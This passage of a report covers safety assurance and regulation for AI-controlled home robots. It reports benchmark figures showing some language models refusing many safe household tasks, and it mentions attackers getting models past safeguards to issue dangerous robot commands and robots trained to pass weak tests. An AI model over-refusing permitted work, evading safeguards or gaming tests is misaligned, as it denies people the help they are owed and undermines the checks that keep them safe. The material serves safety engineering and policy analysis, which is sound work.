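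SACE covers the whole robot and its surroundings in eight stages. The developer defines where the robot will operate, identifies hazardous scenarios, decides how the robot should operate safely and turns that into requirements. The developer then checks the design, looks for ways it could fail, plans for operation outside the defined environment and verifies the result. At each level of the design, every requirement needs direct evidence or a more detailed requirement below it. For example, a requirement not to scald the resident might become a limit on the arm's acceleration, and then a setting in the motion controller.

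SACE leaves out some things that a home-robot maker needs. Hawkins and colleagues assume that somebody has already decided what "sufficiently safe" means. They cover safety work before deployment but not afterwards, and they don't explicitly cover the extra risks of several robots working together. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as suited to "complex but known design domains". A home fits that description less well if the owner can ask the robot for anything.

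AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a single learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, testing and use in the finished system. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* explains that the AMLAS case fits inside the SACE case.

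Suppose a small image model checks whether a hand is holding the mug. The maker might require it to detect an empty handle in 99.9% of cases. The training and test images would have to include bent fingers, bandages, gloves and poor light. Tests on images kept out of training would show whether the model meets the target, and trials on the robot would show whether it still does with a moving camera.

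The method works less well for the models that plan the robot's tasks and control its arms. Paterson and colleagues say they focus mainly on traditional machine learning, not on generative models such as large language models. A maker can specify what a hand detector should do with every image, but can't write a full specification for "help around the house". If the maker bought the model from another company, it may not know what data was used for training.

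In the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, Habli and colleagues connect an ethical argument, a system argument based on SACE, an argument for purpose-built models based on AMLAS, and an argument for general-purpose models. For a general-purpose model, the developer argues for each dangerous capability either that the model can't use it to cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues adapted this structure from an earlier proposal for advanced AI, and say that research on such arguments has not yet had independent scrutiny.

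Most existing safety cases for general-purpose models concern large-scale dangers, such as help with making weapons. A robot maker also has to consider ordinary abilities that become dangerous when a model controls a robot. Written instructions for boiling water are harmless, for example, but a robot arm handling boiling water could scald a nearby toddler. Evidence from the model's developer can therefore support the robot maker's safety case, but it can't replace tests on the robot.

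Choices made in the ethical part of the safety case can also change the physical risk. Habli and colleagues describe a robot that helps people dress at home, which a support team can monitor. Switching off a camera while the user is undressed would protect her privacy, but the team might not see her fall. The maker could use a floor sensor to detect falls instead.

### From a cup of tea to an argument

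Suppose a home robot makes tea for an 82-year-old woman with shaky hands and passes it to her in her armchair. The robot's manufacturer could look for dangers with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, so it can find dangers that arise even when every part works as designed.

The analyst begins with the harm to prevent, which here is a scald, and the situation that leads to it, which is hot tea spilling on the woman. Next, the analyst draws the chain of control. She gives an instruction, the embodied reasoning model plans the task, the VLA chooses the movements, and the motion controller moves the arm. Cameras and a force sensor in the wrist send information back. The analyst then takes each command in the chain and asks how it could be unsafe. For the command to open the gripper, the answers might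 be:

| How the command could be unsafe | What happens |
|---|---|
| Given wrongly | The gripper opens when she is only pointing at the mug |
| Omitted | The gripper stays shut after she takes hold, and the tea spills as she pulls |
| Mistimed | The gripper opens before she has taken the weight |
| Stopped too soon | The gripper opens halfway, catches the handle and tips the mug |

The analyst also has to ask what could cause each unsafe command. For example, a robot handing a mug to a woman might open its gripper when its wrist sensor registers less weight. If she steadies the mug with a palm underneath, the reading drops although she hasn't gripped it. The robot then lets go and the mug tips off her hand, even though the sensor, software and gripper all worked correctly.

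The same questions apply to the protective stop. Suppose the robot is carrying the mug at half a metre per second and stops within a tenth of a second to avoid a cat. It decelerates at 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration due to gravity, which tilts the surface of the tea by about 27 degrees. In a mug 8 centimetres across, the tea rises about 2 centimetres on one side, and sloshing could take it higher. A stop that works as designed could scald someone if the mug is too full. The maker could limit how full the robot fills the mug, or have it use a lid.

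For the early release, the entries in the safety case might look like this, assuming that the mug and tea together weigh 3.9 newtons:

| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Hot tea spills on the resident |
| Unsafe command | The gripper opens before she is holding the mug |
| Requirement | The gripper stays closed until the load on it has been below 0.8 newtons for a full second |
| Claim | The robot releases the mug only when she is holding it |
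| Evidence | 600 handovers to a shaking artificial hand, with no early release |
| Doubt | Her palm or the armrest could take the weight without her gripping the mug |

Because of this doubt, meeting the requirement isn't enough to establish the claim, however many handovers succeed. The maker could add a pressure sensor to the mug's handle, so that the robot lets go only when the person's fingers close around it. The maker could then repeat the test with older volunteers and cool water.

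The 600 handovers also provide weaker evidence than they seem to. By the rule of three, up to 0.5% of handovers could still end in an early release. At that rate, if the woman has four hot drinks a day, there would be about seven early releases a year. If the maker adds a lid and 300 drop tests produce no serious leak, up to 1% of drops could still leak seriously. If the lid and the gripper fail independently, the combined limit is one spill in 20,000 drinks, or one every 14 years in her home. That rate would still cause about 730 spills a year across 10,000 similar homes.

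More tests would lower these limits slowly, but serving cooler tea would reduce the harm immediately. By commonly quoted figures for adults, water at 60°C can cause a serious burn in about five seconds, while water at 50°C takes several minutes. Older skin is thinner and may burn sooner. The maker could therefore have the robot serve tea at no more than 50°C. It is reasonably foreseeable that the woman may find this too cool and reheat the tea herself, so the maker should ask people like her whether they would do so before relying on the lower temperature.

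### Checking instructions one at a time

An STPA team can study in advance how a robot hands over tea, but it can't study every request an owner might make. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that checks each instruction before the robot starts to plan. One of the paper's examples is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter".

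A language model examines the instruction at three levels, first considering the task alone, then adding the environment, and then adding any available information about the user. At each level it checks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangerous consequences that remain after the task, which makes a matrix of 12 cells. In the coffee example, the task involves a hot liquid, and the environment might include toys on the floor. The daughter could be 3 or 30, so the robot should ask her age if that information isn't available.

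SafeGate then uses fixed rules to decide whether to authorise the task, ask a person or refuse. It refuses if a severe hazard can't be prevented. If it lacks critical information or has no template for the hazard, it asks a person. For authorised tasks, it lists conditions that must hold while the robot works, and it stops the robot if one fails.

SafeGate's matrix and STPA find different problems. The matrix can flag an unusual combination, such as hot coffee and an unknown child, in a request the maker never considered. But it doesn't cover a gripper that opens half a second early. A maker could use STPA for the robot's basic actions, such as carrying and releasing, and a SafeGate-style check for the instructions that combine them.

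Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two general language models and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check commands against safety constraints:

| System | Authorised safe tasks | Authorised unsafe tasks | Asked when the task was ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Can't ask |
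| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Can't ask |

SafeGate combined safety and usefulness better than the others on clear-cut tasks. But when the right response was to ask for more information, it usually went ahead or refused (last column). Obi and colleagues present this as a sign that SafeGate can resolve some doubts by reasoning, but a wrong guess about the daughter's age could still lead to a scald.

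The 0% result also comes from only 100 unsafe tasks, so SafeGate could still authorise up to about 3% of similar ones. The tasks were synthetic, and the team that built SafeGate also produced the benchmark. In a further test in a household simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 scenarios, but all of them were hazardous, so the test couldn't measure how often SafeGate would block safe ones.

The fixed rules can't cover a hazard that the language model leaves out of the matrix. SafeGate also asks the user to write a new template when a hazard doesn't match an existing one. An owner who wants a task finished may write any template that lets the robot continue, so in a home product the manufacturer should approve new templates.

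### Can a simple layer bound an untrusted model?

Nobody can verify a large AI model, so many robot makers rely on the much simpler safety layer between the model and the motors. If engineers can show that this layer blocks every dangerous movement, the model's output matters much less. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the same principle in older safety-critical systems, where a monitor switches to a simpler controller if the advanced one leaves its safe range.

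Anderson and Dennis (2023) make this argument unusually clearly in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, where they present a safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel from the surface. The robot uses machine learning to recognise its surroundings. The main danger they consider is that it hits the pond wall or the contents, and they offer two ways to prevent this.

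In the simpler design, whiskers surround the robot, and any whisker that touches something presses a switch that cuts power to the propellers. The switch can't steer the robot round the obstacle, but engineers can predict how it behaves and calculate how often it will fail. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that a site could use this method now. The robot's other systems still have to avoid most obstacles, because constant stops would wear out the switches and tempt operators to disable them.

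In the other design, a program with explicit rules steers the robot away from danger if either the image model or a separate sensor, such as sonar, detects an obstacle. The safety case doesn't rely on the image model, so the separate sensor has to be good enough on its own. Engineers could check the rules mathematically, but Anderson and Dennis say the tools for doing this aren't yet mature enough for a nuclear site.

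Their case is a framework for discussion, not an approved case for a real machine, and some parts are placeholders. It still shows that a safety case for an AI-driven robot can be fairly short if the AI has no safety function. The pond also makes the case easier to make, because a floating robot stays upright without power.

A robot that moves among people needs a more capable layer. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, split the controller in two. A large model interprets camera images and instructions, then passes a short list of numbers to a tiny neural network, which also receives safety sensor readings and chooses the movement. The tiny network has only two layers of 32 units, small enough for engineers to analyse with existing tools.

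The analysis covers every list of numbers that the large model could send, so the result doesn't depend on the model being right. It divides the possible inputs into a region where the network passes and a region where it doesn't. In the second region, a separate program checks each movement and replaces any unsafe one. The robots broke none of the specified safety rules in three simulated settings, and the team also ran one of the systems on a real wheeled robot.

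This kind of verification still leaves some uncertainty. The analysis works partly by sampling, so a small share of the approved region may be unsafe. Corsi and colleagues give an upper limit for how often the robot breaks a safety rule, which holds with a chosen level of confidence:

violation rate ≤ ρ × d × μ

Here ρ is the largest share of the approved region that may be unsafe, μ is the share of all inputs that the region covers, and d measures how much the robot's time is concentrated in particular situations. If ρ is 0.1%, μ is 90% and d is 20, meaning the robot spends up to 20 times as long in some situations as it would if its time were spread evenly, the limit is 0.001 × 20 × 0.9, or 1.8%. The true rate may be far lower, but the maker can't claim it is zero.

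The analysis also takes the sensor readings as given. The indoor robot measured distance along 11 laser beams spread over the 180 degrees in front of it. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are about 31 centimetres apart one metre away from the robot, and a toddler's leg could fit between them. The network would then choose a movement that is safe according to its readings but unsafe for the toddler. A maker can reduce this problem by using a scanner with more closely spaced beams, and has to test the scanner as thoroughly as the software.

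How well a simple layer works depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | What the layer can measure | Does it bound the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The arm moves too fast | Joint speed | Yes |
| The arm presses too hard | Force or motor current | Yes, if the arm then lets go |
| The robot enters a forbidden room | Position on a map | Yes, while the position is accurate |
| The robot falls | Tilt, joint angles and pressure under the feet | Only partly |
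| The robot pours bleach into a cup | Nothing that reliably identifies bleach | No |

To keep the robot within limits on speed, force and zones, the layer can always slow it, stop it or make it release its grip. The maker still has to choose the right limits, which remain uncertain for children and older people.

When a robot begins to fall, the safety layer may have no safe movement available. Suppose the model makes a humanoid lean far forward over a sofa. By the time the layer detects too much tilt, stopping would make the robot topple, and a recovery step would land on someone's foot. The layer has to act while the robot can still recover, so it needs an accurate prediction of balance that allows for slippery floors and unexpected pushes. The maker of a legged robot should therefore support its claim about falls with push tests and a clear space around the robot, in addition to the layer.

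A physical safety filter usually lacks the information to prevent semantic hazards. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, give the example of a robot that hands someone a knife. The filter can keep the arm slow but can't determine whether this person should have a knife. A language model might be able to, but it is too slow to prevent a collision. They recommend one check on the robot's plans and another on its movements. The researchers quoted in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) also argue against relying on "a single guardrail at the end".

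A second check helps only if it catches hazards that the first one misses. Suppose a planner and a separate checking model each miss one hazard in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same hazard about one time in 10,000. If a tenth of their mistakes have a shared cause, such as an unlabelled bottle that neither can identify, that rises to about one in 1,000. A maker that uses the same model for both jobs may gain very little from the second check, so it should test the pair together and report how often both fail.

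The safety case therefore needs separate claims for the two kinds of danger. The maker can support "the arm never exceeds its speed limit" mainly with engineering analysis, but even a strong argument for that claim adds almost nothing to the case for "the robot rarely gives someone a dangerous object". The maker can support this second claim only with tests, a restricted list of tasks and measures such as locked cupboards.

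### Malicious instructions and intrusion

The maker also has to consider people who try to make the robot do harm. Penn Engineering reports that researchers have got AI models to send robots dangerous commands despite the makers' safeguards. An intruder might also reach the robot through its network connection. In both cases, the maker has to support a claim such as "no instruction or network message can switch off the protective stop, raise the speed limit or install unapproved software".

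A separate safety computer is strong evidence for part of this claim, provided that the AI model and the network can't change its settings. It limits how fast the arm moves even if someone has taken over everything else. It doesn't prevent slow but dangerous acts, such as turning on a hob. The maker could make those acts require a physical control, such as a button on the hob that the owner has to press.

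Failure rates from ordinary tests are a poor measure of the risk from a deliberate attack. If a robot obeys one harmful request in 1,000, an ordinary owner may never make that request, but an attacker who finds it can repeat it on every robot of the same model. The maker should therefore have independent specialists look for weaknesses and should state how quickly it can repair the whole fleet. It also has to repeat this work regularly, because a robot that was secure at launch may not be a year later.

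Engineers write security cases to argue that a system is protected against attack. These have the same structure as safety cases, but the practice is less mature. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) found hardly any methods for checking the quality of security cases in the literature it reviewed. Feakins and colleagues note that safety and security cases have traditionally been separate fields. A robot's safety and security cases have to agree, because a security team might want the robot to shut down during an attack while the safety team knows that this would make it fall over.

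Most misuse is not malicious. An owner may tape over a sensor because the robot keeps stopping for the dog. The maker can expect this, so it should count needless stops during home trials and then show that the robot does not move when a sensor is covered.

### Criticisms and replies

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. Their work had become a paperwork exercise and missed serious dangers. A robot maker could easily make the same assumption after its robots have operated for thousands of hours without injuring anyone.

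*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the main criticisms of safety cases. A team trying to show that its robot is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. One remedy is to have a second team try to show that the robot is dangerous. Some AI researchers have proposed a formal "risk case" for this purpose. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason to be cautious about formal risk cases, but a maker can still pay outsiders to find the worst flaw in its safety argument.

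Paper compliance is harder to prevent, because a polished document can look like careful engineering. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence, and that the work should start with the design and continue until the last machine goes out of use. They give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, not just because they pass a final test. They say many safety cases for advanced AI concentrate too much on the decision to release.

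A medical example from Habli and colleagues shows how the process can improve a design. An AI system for treating sepsis recommended sudden large changes in the dose of a drug in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors treating the same patients. The team treated these changes as a hazard and altered the model and its training, which reduced the figure to 8%. They found a specific danger and reduced it, which didn't happen with the Nimrod. However, 8% is still well above the doctors' rate, and this is one example from developers of the method.

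Critics also complain that safety cases rarely show how confident a reader should be. If a claim depends on ten others, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%, even though each one looks well supported. The maker can state the main doubt beside each claim, as in the tea example, and explain whether the robot would still be acceptably safe if the doubt turned out to be right. Putting a number on every claim wouldn't solve the problem, because a figure such as "95% sure that the hazard list is complete" is mostly guesswork.

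The broadest criticism of safety cases is that nobody has shown they prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues, who develop and promote them, acknowledge that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, not because of conclusive evidence. Leveson, who developed STPA, is among the critics they cite. A fair test would be difficult, since industries that adopt safety cases usually tighten other rules at the same time. A buyer can still ask the maker to name a hazard its team discovered while preparing the case and the design change that followed. If the maker can't, the team probably wrote the case after finishing the robot.

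## What does the law require before sale or use?

In the United States, a home robot can go on sale without anyone approving its physical safety. In the European Union, most makers assess their own robots, declare that they meet the rules and answer to the authorities afterwards. China plans mandatory standards for humanoids but has not finished them. A maker's own safety case may therefore be the most thorough check a robot gets before it enters a home.

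### What a maker has to do in the EU

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Under Article 8, a maker may sell a robot only if it meets the health and safety requirements in Annex III, both when used as intended and in conditions the maker can reasonably foresee.

The maker starts with a risk assessment that follows nearly the same steps as ISO 12100. Under Article 10, it then puts together a technical file with evidence that the robot complies, draws up a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. It must keep the file for at least ten years and give the authorities the source code if they need it to check compliance. For most robots, the CE mark is the maker's own statement that the robot complies and doesn't mean anyone else has tested it.

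These duties apply to commercial supply even if it is free, so a start-up that lends robots to volunteer families probably has to complete the assessment before lending them. The exemption for research machines covers only temporary use in laboratories. A company that builds robots for its own factory has the same duties as one that sells them. An importer has to check that the foreign maker has done the assessment, and takes on the maker's duties if it sells the robot under its own brand.

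Some Annex III requirements are hard for a legged robot to meet. A power failure must not create a hazardous situation or make the robot drop what it is holding. After a normal stop, power to the motors must be cut, which would make a standing humanoid fall. The regulation allows a monitored stop with the power on where the machine's operation requires one. If current technology can't fully meet a requirement, the maker must come as close as possible. A humanoid maker may have to rely on this last rule for falls, and should then explain why it didn't use a wheeled base.

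Annex III has detailed rules on guards, sharp edges and stop buttons, but no specific rule against a robot putting bleach in a drinking cup. The maker must still consider semantic hazards such as this, because the risk assessment covers every hazard the machine may create. However, the maker gets very little guidance on what is good enough.

After the sale, national authorities can order the maker to fix, withdraw or recall a dangerous robot. Under Article 45, they can do so even if the robot meets every requirement.

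Some home robots may not count as machinery under the EU's Machinery Regulation. The regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the low-voltage or radio equipment directives, and the EU gives a washing machine with Wi-Fi as an example. The regulation doesn't define "household appliance", so a maker might argue that a robot that does the laundry is one too. That argument seems weak for a humanoid, especially since the EU listed the European version of ISO 13482 under the old machinery directive. A cautious maker would follow the Machinery Regulation.

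### Robots that learn

The Machinery Regulation has extra rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The maker has to assess how the behaviour may foreseeably develop after the sale. The robot must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct it. If software performs a safety function, the robot has to record data on its safety decisions, and the maker has to keep each record for a year. The "defined task" requirement is hard to apply to a robot advertised as able to help with anything, so its maker will probably need a list of permitted tasks, as in a safety case.

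An outside assessment is compulsory only if a self-evolving system uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A notified body, which is a testing organisation that an EU country has authorised for this work, then assesses that system but not the rest of the robot. This is how the rule seems to apply to three designs:

| What the learned model does | Does it keep learning after sale? | Does it need a notified body? |
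|---|---|---|
| Moves the arm, while a conventional safety computer limits speed and force | Yes or no | No |
| Detects people and triggers the protective stop | Yes | Yes |
| Detects people and triggers the protective stop | No | Unclear |

Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that stops learning before it is sold. This case matters most because developers usually finish training a model before they install it. On a narrow reading, the term covers only models that continue to learn after the sale. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, give this reading some support because they exempt software that can't learn or evolve. But they describe that software as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, which hardly fits a neural network. The European Union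 also justifies outside assessment by citing these systems' opacity and dependence on data, and a network that has stopped learning still has both.

The European Commission is writing a guide that could settle the question, although it won't be legally binding. As of October 2026, the guide's editors still hadn't agreed on the text about AI-based safety functions, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by the compliance software company IBF Solutions. So Agility, for example, may not know whether Digit 5's system for detecting people needs outside assessment.

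The rule may also discourage makers from relying on safety training. Suppose a maker trains its vision-language-action model (VLA) to refuse to hand tablets to children. If the maker counts this refusal as a protective measure, the refusal arguably becomes a learned safety function, and the maker may need a notified body to assess the robot. The maker can assess the robot itself if it trains the same model but doesn't count the refusal.

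The rules for software updates are fairly lenient. A change is a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment, only if the maker did not foresee or plan it, it increases the risk, and it requires certain kinds of new protective measures. A maker that plans monthly updates must cover them in its original risk assessment, but it can hardly assess a model it hasn't trained yet.

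### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the Act treats machinery. Before the change, the maker of a robot with high-risk AI would have had to comply in full with both the AI Act and EU machinery law.

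Machinery has moved from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, so most of the Act no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in robots. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation on subjects such as data quality, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself applies from January 2027, so makers may work under it for about 18 months before the additions take effect.

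Many robots may fall outside the new requirements even then. AI in a product is high-risk only if the AI is either a safety component or the product itself, and the product's own safety law requires an outside assessment. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for convenience or automation isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. A VLA's failure clearly could endanger people. But if a conventional safety computer limits the robot, the law doesn't require an outside assessment, so the VLA probably isn't high-risk.

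If a home robot counted as a radio-equipped appliance instead of machinery, the AI Act itself would still apply to any high-risk AI in it, also from 2 August 2028.

### When no harmonised standard covers the robot

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a robot built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. These standards are voluntary, so a maker can use another solution if it shows in the technical file that the robot still meets the requirements.

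In April 2026, the Commission still had not made its first decision listing standards for the new regulation, according to draft minutes from the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which brings together national authorities and other specialists. Until those standards are available, makers have to base their risk assessments on current technical standards, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). To limit their liability, they should also take account of the latest science and technology.

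A company selling a home humanoid could start with ISO 12100 and ISO 13482, then add its own tests for falls and semantic hazards. The planned ISO standard for balancing robots won't cover robots used in homes. Where the existing standards don't fit, the maker has to explain why its own solution is safe enough, and a safety case is a good way to organise that explanation.

Makers of devices that detect people, such as safety scanners, must have them assessed by a notified body (an outside assessor) unless they fully apply harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Humanoids aren't on the list of products subject to this rule, so their makers may not need an outside assessment, despite the lack of a standard.

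### The United States

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most household products. It can set mandatory standards, but it has to rely on a voluntary one if that would reduce the risk enough and most makers would follow it. It has no mandatory standard for home humanoids and doesn't approve them before sale. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard has to report it within 24 hours. The CPSC can then seek a recall, or ask a court to act against an imminent danger.

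A home robot sold for ordinary chores needs no approval before sale for how it moves, grips or falls, but it must meet some other requirements. Its radio needs authorisation under federal communications rules, which cover interference and exposure to radio waves. Its lithium battery has to pass transport tests, which reduce the risk of fire during shipping but don't show that the battery is safe after a year of knocks in the home. If the maker sells the robot as a medical device, for example for rehabilitation, the Food and Drug Administration may have to clear it first.

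In workplaces, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates the employer, not the robot's maker. Employers must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure someone. OSHA has binding rules on subjects such as lockout and machine guarding but no specific standard for robots. It can inspect sites, fine employers and ask a court to stop work that puts people in imminent danger.

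OSHA also recognises private laboratories that certify electrical equipment for workplaces. The 2025 headline about an "OSHA-Recognized Safety Approval" for Agility may refer to approval by one of these laboratories, in which case OSHA had recognised the laboratory but had not approved the robot.

Someone injured by a robot can sue the maker under state law for a faulty part, an unsafe design or a missing warning. Injured employees usually receive workers' compensation instead of suing their employer, but can often still sue the robot's maker. Following a voluntary standard helps the maker's defence but doesn't usually decide the case.

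The threat of a lawsuit gives makers a limited incentive to be careful. The injured person has to show what was defective, which is hard if the cause was a neural network's decision and the maker has the logs. A start-up may also go bankrupt before the trial. Proving a defect may become easier in the EU, where a new product liability directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, and courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

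### China

In 2026 China released a national standards system for humanoid robots. Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI* reports that more than 120 research institutions, companies and users developed it under the industry ministry's technical committee. It has six parts: common basics, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. Several parts concern physical safety, but the system is mainly a framework for individual standards, so makers still need those standards for details such as how hard an arm may strike someone.

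On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) asked for comments on a proposed mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. According to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), robots would have to identify themselves as robots and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. The proposal also covers privacy, algorithms, social fairness and accountability.

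Very little in China's proposed ethics rules for humanoid robots concerns physical injury. Users would have to confirm intimate physical contact in advance, but this consent rule doesn't limit how much force a robot can use. A unique identifier for each robot could help a maker trace dangerous units for a recall. The "kill switch" mentioned in Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* would turn off only the robot's emotional modes, not its motors.

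The ministry plans nine mandatory standards, including the ethics standard, and allows 18 months to develop each, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026), which relays a report from the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. The article describes only the ethics standard, so it is unclear whether the others would limit force or require fall tests. If work began in January 2027, the standards would be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest.

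Once a mandatory standard takes effect, Chinese law bans the production, sale and import of products that fail it. Even before then, makers have a general legal duty not to sell unreasonably dangerous products. China also plans to require export licences for certain legged robots from 29 December 2026, because of their possible military uses rather than product safety.

### How the three compare

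| | Who assesses the robot | When | Against what | Power to stop sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The maker, with a notified body for some learned safety functions | Before sale or first use | Annex III of the Machinery Regulation | Authorities can ban, withdraw or recall it |
| US, homes | The maker, largely as it chooses | No set time for physical safety as a whole | Voluntary standards | The CPSC can seek a recall or go to court |
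| US, workplaces | The employer | While people work near the robot | The duty to prevent recognised hazards, plus rules such as lockout | OSHA can act against the employer but can't recall the robot |
| China | Not yet clear for the planned standards | Probably from mid-2028 | Nine planned mandatory standards, at least one of them mainly about ethics | Authorities can stop sales of products that fail a mandatory standard in force |

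Of these rules, the EU's are the strictest before sale, but a dangerous robot could still reach homes if its maker assessed it poorly.

### Should outside testing be mandatory?

Makers have a financial interest in passing their own robots in safety tests, and a family can't check the results before buying one. The people most at risk, such as a visiting toddler, may not have chosen the robot. A recall or lawsuit usually comes after someone has been hurt, whereas compulsory testing could catch frequent dangers earlier. Using a dummy, Chen and colleagues found that a robot arm would give dangerous objects to a baby, and an independent laboratory would need only a day or two to find the same thing.

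The number of robots is also growing quickly. Global Times reports that China produced more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and expected to produce more than 100,000 over the full year.

The EU could require outside assessment of humanoids without writing a new law. Under Article 6, the Commission can add a category of machine to the compulsory list if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets one of several further conditions, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Home humanoids seem to meet both of those conditions, so the main question is whether the Commission would consider the risk serious enough.

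The strongest argument against fixed rules is that nobody yet knows which tests predict injuries. Safe contact limits for humanoids are unknown, and simulators may not predict how often a robot breaks a safety rule. A poor compulsory test could lead makers to train their robots to pass it. It could also give families false confidence, especially if the maker replaces the certified software a month later. Rules written for one design can also make another more dangerous. For example, cutting the power to a standing humanoid can make it fall.

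Cost is another objection, since companies with only a few dozen robots would find certification much harder to afford than large companies would. *AI omnibus* (2026), from the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, claims that ending double assessment under the AI Act and machinery law will save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. Even if that figure is right, the saving comes from removing a duplicate assessment, so it is no argument against assessing each robot once.

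Consumer advocates see the same change as a loss of protection. In IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, Agustin Reyna of the consumer group BEUC says the Omnibus creates "dangerous loopholes" and that later Commission acts could weaken existing safeguards. The Commission's additions to the Machinery Regulation must provide protection consistent with the AI Act, so the strength of the safeguards depends largely on how it writes them.

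The case for compulsory testing is already strong for hazards that laboratories can measure. An independent laboratory could check whether a home robot's battery survives knocks and spills, whether its protective stop is reliable, how hard its arm can hit and what happens when the power fails mid-step. A fixed pass mark for semantic hazards would be premature, but regulators could require an independent reviewer to examine the safety case and run private tests, with the results published for buyers. The rules would need to specify which software updates require a new test, because otherwise a maker could certify a cautious model and replace it after the sale.

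## How should the results decide whether and how widely to deploy?

In most cases the law lets a maker decide when a robot is safe enough to sell, so the maker needs its own way to turn test results into a decision. It can use a deployment gate, which a robot passes only if it achieves stated results. The maker should set the required results before testing starts, because a team that has already promised delivery dates will find it easy to argue that a slightly worse number is good enough.

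### Choices between yes and no

A robot that tidies safely but forgets pans on the hob may still be fit for sale as a robot that doesn't cook. The maker has several options between refusing to release a robot and selling it to anyone:

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A severe danger remains and nobody has a workable fix | The robot still gives tablets to a child dummy after retraining |
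| Redesign | A change to the robot would remove the danger | Wheels replace legs |
| Restrict tasks or places | The danger comes from a few tasks or places | The robot won't approach a hob |
| Require supervision | A person could notice the danger and prevent it in time | An operator watches the robot sort medicines |
| Release to a capped number | The known dangers are under control, but rare ones may remain | 1,000 homes for a year |
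| Release generally | The operating record covers the kinds of people likely to buy the robot | Open sale, with monitoring |

A maker can combine these, for example by banning cooking and supervising everything that involves medicines. A restriction counts only if the robot enforces it, because an owner who bought a robot to help with dinner will probably ignore a ban that appears only in the manual. This is also why redesign is usually better than restriction. Supervision suits slow dangers, such as a tablet in the wrong box, because a remote operator reacts too late to stop a fast-moving arm.

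### How much risk is acceptable?

The threshold for deployment could be a fixed injury rate, such as one serious injury a year for every 10,000 homes. Buyers can compare robots against it, but it is an average across all homes. If only one home in ten has a toddler and toddlers suffer all the injuries, those families face ten times the stated rate. The maker should therefore set the limit for the people most at risk. A fixed rate also gives the maker no reason to improve a robot that already meets it.

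Another approach is parity, which means that the robot may injure no more people than the person or appliance that did the job before. The baseline for this comparison is usually missing, because nobody has counted everyday accidents such as parents spilling tea. Parity can also move the risk from one person to another. Suppose a man sometimes cuts his finger when he loads the dishwasher. His robot never cuts him, but it leaves the knives pointing up, and his daughter falls on one. The number of injuries hasn't changed, but the daughter now bears the risk of a robot that benefits her father.

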